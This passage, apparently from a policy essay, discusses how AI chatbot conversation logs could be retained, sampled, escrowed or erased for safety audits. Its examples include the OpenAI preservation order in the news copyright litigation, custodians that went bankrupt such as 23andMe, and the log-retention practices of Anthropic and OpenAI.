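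Stein rejected the appeal on June 26. He thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

Auditors have the same worry about other kinds of misuse. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful. If users delete half of the harmful ones and a tenth of the rest, 500 harmful conversations remain among about 900,000. The auditor would find a rate of 0.056% instead of 0.1%, which is 44% too low, even though the developer had hidden nothing.

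### Two users who tried to intervene

On May 19, Jason Bramble, the president of Spark Innovations, asked to join the case. In *Motion to Intervene by Jason Bramble, President of Spark Innovations Corp*, he objected to OpenAI keeping business data generated by his company and its subsidiary. Wang denied the motion because a company needs a lawyer to appear in court, and Bramble wasn't a lawyer.

Aidan Hunt, another user without a lawyer, filed a motion on June 6. Hunt claimed a constitutional privacy interest and a "contractual property interest" in the confidentiality of the chats, and a right to have them deleted on schedule. Wang denied this motion too in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, because Hunt hadn't attached a claim or defense, as the rules require, and because users' privacy was a side issue in a copyright case. She also thought OpenAI could argue the privacy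 point itself.

Wang also considered Hunt too late, because the news organizations had described the deletions in a court filing in February. Few ChatGPT users would have known to look there. Hunt's property claim didn't help, because Wang wanted to know what the dispute was about, not who owned the chats.

Hunt had predicted that the court would later make OpenAI hand the preserved data to the plaintiffs. Wang replied that the order's purpose was only to find out whether the deleted chats differed from the ones OpenAI kept. A random sample can show this. On May 29 she ordered sampling from the tables in which OpenAI keeps chats searchable for 30 days, but the duty to preserve everything continued for almost four more months. The news organizations could object that a sample would leave out most of the individual infringing outputs. An auditor estimating how often a chatbot gives dangerous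 advice doesn't need every instance, so the auditor would have a weaker case for keeping everything.

### How the duty ended

The two sides agreed to end OpenAI's duty to keep new data as of September 26, 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also had to keep saving logs from accounts linked to dozens of website domains that the news organizations had listed.

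In October 2025, OpenAI said the remaining data covered April to September of that year. It stored the data separately from its other systems, allowed only a small legal and security team to access it, and said it would not turn the data over to anyone "at this time." The 20 million conversations it later turned over came from a separate sampling process.

The parties still disagree about whether OpenAI obeyed the order. In their July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI continued to delete logs after May 13. They say OpenAI had to replace more than a million conversations in the sample of 20 million because it had deleted the originals, and another 731,402 because of a processing error. In their view, the replacements left the sample with too few conversations in which ChatGPT had retrieved articles from the web.

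OpenAI didn't immediately respond when O'Brien and Noveck asked for comment on the motion (*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). In March, Wang had put off deciding an earlier request for sanctions and ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

Whoever is right, the developer should copy the conversations an auditor chooses into separate storage on the same day, not after months of negotiation over access. The two sides can decide later who may read them.

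### The auditor's own copies

If the auditor takes a copy of the logs, her contract could follow HIPAA's rule for business associates and require her to return or destroy it when the audit ends. She would usually sign a certificate of destruction, but this doesn't prove that every copy is gone, including any on laptops or in backups.

Encryption gives somewhat better protection. The developer can encrypt the conversations it supplies and have a third party hold the key and destroy it on a fixed date. Every encrypted copy, including forgotten backups, then becomes unreadable at once. This fails if someone has saved the decrypted text or the key. Query access avoids most of the problem because the text never leaves the developer.

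An auditor who destroys all her records can't defend her findings. US rules require auditors of listed companies to keep their working papers, the records of what they examined and concluded, for seven years. Congress tightened the law on destroying audit records after Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the failed energy company Enron, shredded documents about its client.

For each conversation, an AI auditor could keep only a reference code, the date, the model version, her judgment and the reason for it in her working papers. For the few conversations that decided a finding, she could add an edited excerpt, such as Jess's remark about seeing her father on Friday, with a note that he had died. She would return or destroy everything else, but a second auditor should first check the conversations she excerpted, because later reviewers will have only the excerpts. If the developer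 then deletes the originals, the auditor's papers become the only record, and lawyers who want that record will request it from her.

If a user in Lisbon deletes a chat in April that an auditor copied in March, the auditor still has her copy after the developer deletes the original. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a company that erases data on request to tell each recipient, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The developer could send the auditor the chat's reference code without the user's name, and the auditor could then erase the text but keep her judgment of the chat.

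An auditor who erases a log excerpt wouldn't have to change the count in her report. Anthropic already treats training data similarly. If a user deletes a chat, the company leaves it out of future training but doesn't remove the chat's influence from models already trained. A private auditor with a voluntary contract would have less legal ground than a regulator for refusing to erase an excerpt, so her contract should say in advance what she may keep.

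### When the custodian fails or is sold

A retention rule is only useful while somebody is responsible for the records. In 2015, someone took patients' files from Filefax, an Illinois company that stored medical records, to a recycling plant to sell as scrap paper. Filefax went out of business while HHS was investigating it. HHS concluded that the company had either left the records of about 2,150 patients in an unlocked truck or let an unauthorized person remove them. Because Filefax had already closed, the $100,000 settlement that its court-appointed receiver paid in 2018 could not deter it from mishandling records again.

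When a failed health care business can't afford to store patient records, US bankruptcy law requires the trustee to advertise in a newspaper that patients have a year to claim them. The trustee must also try to contact patients and insurers directly during the first six months. If nobody claims the records, the trustee asks federal agencies to take them, and may destroy them if no agency does.

No such procedure covers chat logs, which are more likely to be sold than abandoned. The genetic testing company 23andMe held data on about 15 million customers when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. HIPAA generally didn't apply because the company sold tests directly to consumers. More than two dozen states sued to stop it from selling the data without each customer's consent. In June, the court approved a $305 million sale to TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne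 Wojcicki. The buyer promised to follow the existing privacy policies and let customers delete their data.

By then, about 1.9 million customers had already asked 23andMe to do so. That was a sensible precaution, but a similar rush at a chatbot company would be a problem for an auditor. If Character.AI's developer went bankrupt and many users deleted their chats to keep them from a buyer, they would also erase evidence of how the chatbot behaved toward them. The remaining users' logs might pass to a company that had made no promises to auditors.

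A legislature could require any buyer to take over the seller's audit duties along with its logs. It could also require the failing company to give a regulator a small random sample of the logs, under the same confidentiality rules as any other audit, before users receive the notice inviting them to delete them. That would override some users' wishes, so the sample should be no larger than a specific inquiry requires.

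### Logs the developer can't read

Some logs are kept for months, but the developer cannot access them. Anthropic moved toward this arrangement after requiring 30-day retention for its most capable models in June 2026. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains the requirement on the grounds that some misuse shows only across many requests, which is also the reason OpenAI gives for its own monitoring.

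The requirement put off some business customers, according to The Stack. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers store the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts, with their own encryption keys and retention policies, while Anthropic's automated systems look for misuse. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them.

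Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30-day retention as the default but temporarily lets eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention in their internal applications.

With Private Safety Processing, OpenAI still has a list of alerts that an auditor can count. Under Anthropic's system, the auditor might have to ask each customer for both the alerts and the text. A bank may be unwilling to show her that an employee tried to misuse Claude, and it may have chosen to keep the data for only a few weeks.

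An audit law could make the customer a custodian in its own right, required to keep logs for a minimum period and to answer the auditor. The auditor could then ask a random sample of customers instead of all of them, much as Medicare samples claims.

Even this isn't practical with consumers. OpenAI has said it plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages so that only the user's device can decrypt them. If it does, the auditor will be able to read only what users choose to give her. When a model runs entirely on a phone, the developer may have no log at all.

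Phones could still report a few statistics without revealing what any one user did. In a method called randomized response, each phone flips a virtual coin. On heads it reports truthfully whether a certain harm occurred. On tails it flips again and reports yes or no at random. A "yes" from Maria's phone would prove very little about her. If p is the true share of affected users, the expected share of yes answers is 0.25 + 0.5p, so the auditor can estimate p by subtracting 0.25 from the observed share and doubling the result.

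With a million phones, her estimate would be within about 0.17 percentage points of the truth 95% of the time. That is good enough for a harm that affects 2% of users but useless for one that affects one in 10,000, because the error could be 17 times the rate she is trying to measure. Each phone also has to detect the harm on its own, so the auditor would be counting a classifier's judgments without being able to check them against the conversations.

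### Keeping less without keeping nothing

Developers could keep enough for an audit without storing every conversation for years. Each of the main designs loses something different.

| Design | What the auditor can do | What she loses |
|---|---|---|
| Delete most text quickly, keep a random sample for longer | Estimate how common a harm is | Nearly every individual incident |
| Keep only flagged conversations | Check how staff handled flags | Harms the classifier missed, and the true rate |
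| Keep metadata longer than text | Check times, versions and reviews | The ability to judge whether an answer or score was right |
| Put encrypted logs or their key in escrow | Recover the evidence after a dispute or bankruptcy | Speed and money, with an added risk of leaks |

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations a day. If the developer deletes most of them after 30 days but keeps a random one in 10,000 for two years, it will hold about 7.3 million older conversations at a time. A harm that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will appear about 73 times among them, enough to estimate its rate to within about 23%. Each of Maria's chats has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being in the sample, but so does a chat with someone who later commits a murder, which makes this design poor for investigating a particular disaster.

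Sampling conversations also breaks up users' histories. To capture delusional spirals, the developer would have to sample users instead and keep everything the chosen users wrote. This intrudes much more on a few people, who should at least know that it can happen.

Deleted chats need a separate rule. Keeping them in the sample would break the promise developers make to users, but dropping them would bring back the bias that worried Stein. Developers usually take 30 days to erase a deleted chat. As a compromise, software could use that time to assign each sampled chat to a category, such as medical advice or self-harm, and keep only the category after the text is erased. The auditor could then see whether users delete some kinds of conversation more often and adjust her estimate. Relying on the software's labels for deleted chats is a weakness, but a smaller one than ignoring those chats.

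Keeping only flagged conversations takes little storage, and Anthropic already does something close to this by keeping them longer than other conversations. Metadata such as times, model versions and scores also takes up little space and reveals less than text, but a self-harm score attached to an account at 3 a.m. is sensitive even without the conversation.

Escrow means giving something to a third party to hold until agreed conditions are met. In the safest version, the developer holds the encrypted logs and the escrow agent holds only the key, so neither can read the logs alone. The agent releases the key when, for example, a regulator has made a specific request and a judge has rejected the developer's objection. Destroying the key after two years would end access to every copy that is still encrypted. If the developer goes out of business, the logs could be lost and the key would be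 useless, so the agent or a regulator would also need an encrypted backup.

Developers could serve most audits by keeping a random sample of logs, with its key in escrow, and by keeping flagged chats and review notes for longer. But police and litigants can ask for any records that exist. The news organizations wanted ChatGPT's logs for a copyright case, although OpenAI had kept them to run its service. If a law required developers to keep a sample for auditors, it should also prohibit other uses of that sample, including as evidence against the users who appear in it. This ban would sometimes keep relevant evidence out of court, but litigants would usually be no worse off than without the audit rule, because the developer would otherwise have deleted most of those conversations after 30 days.
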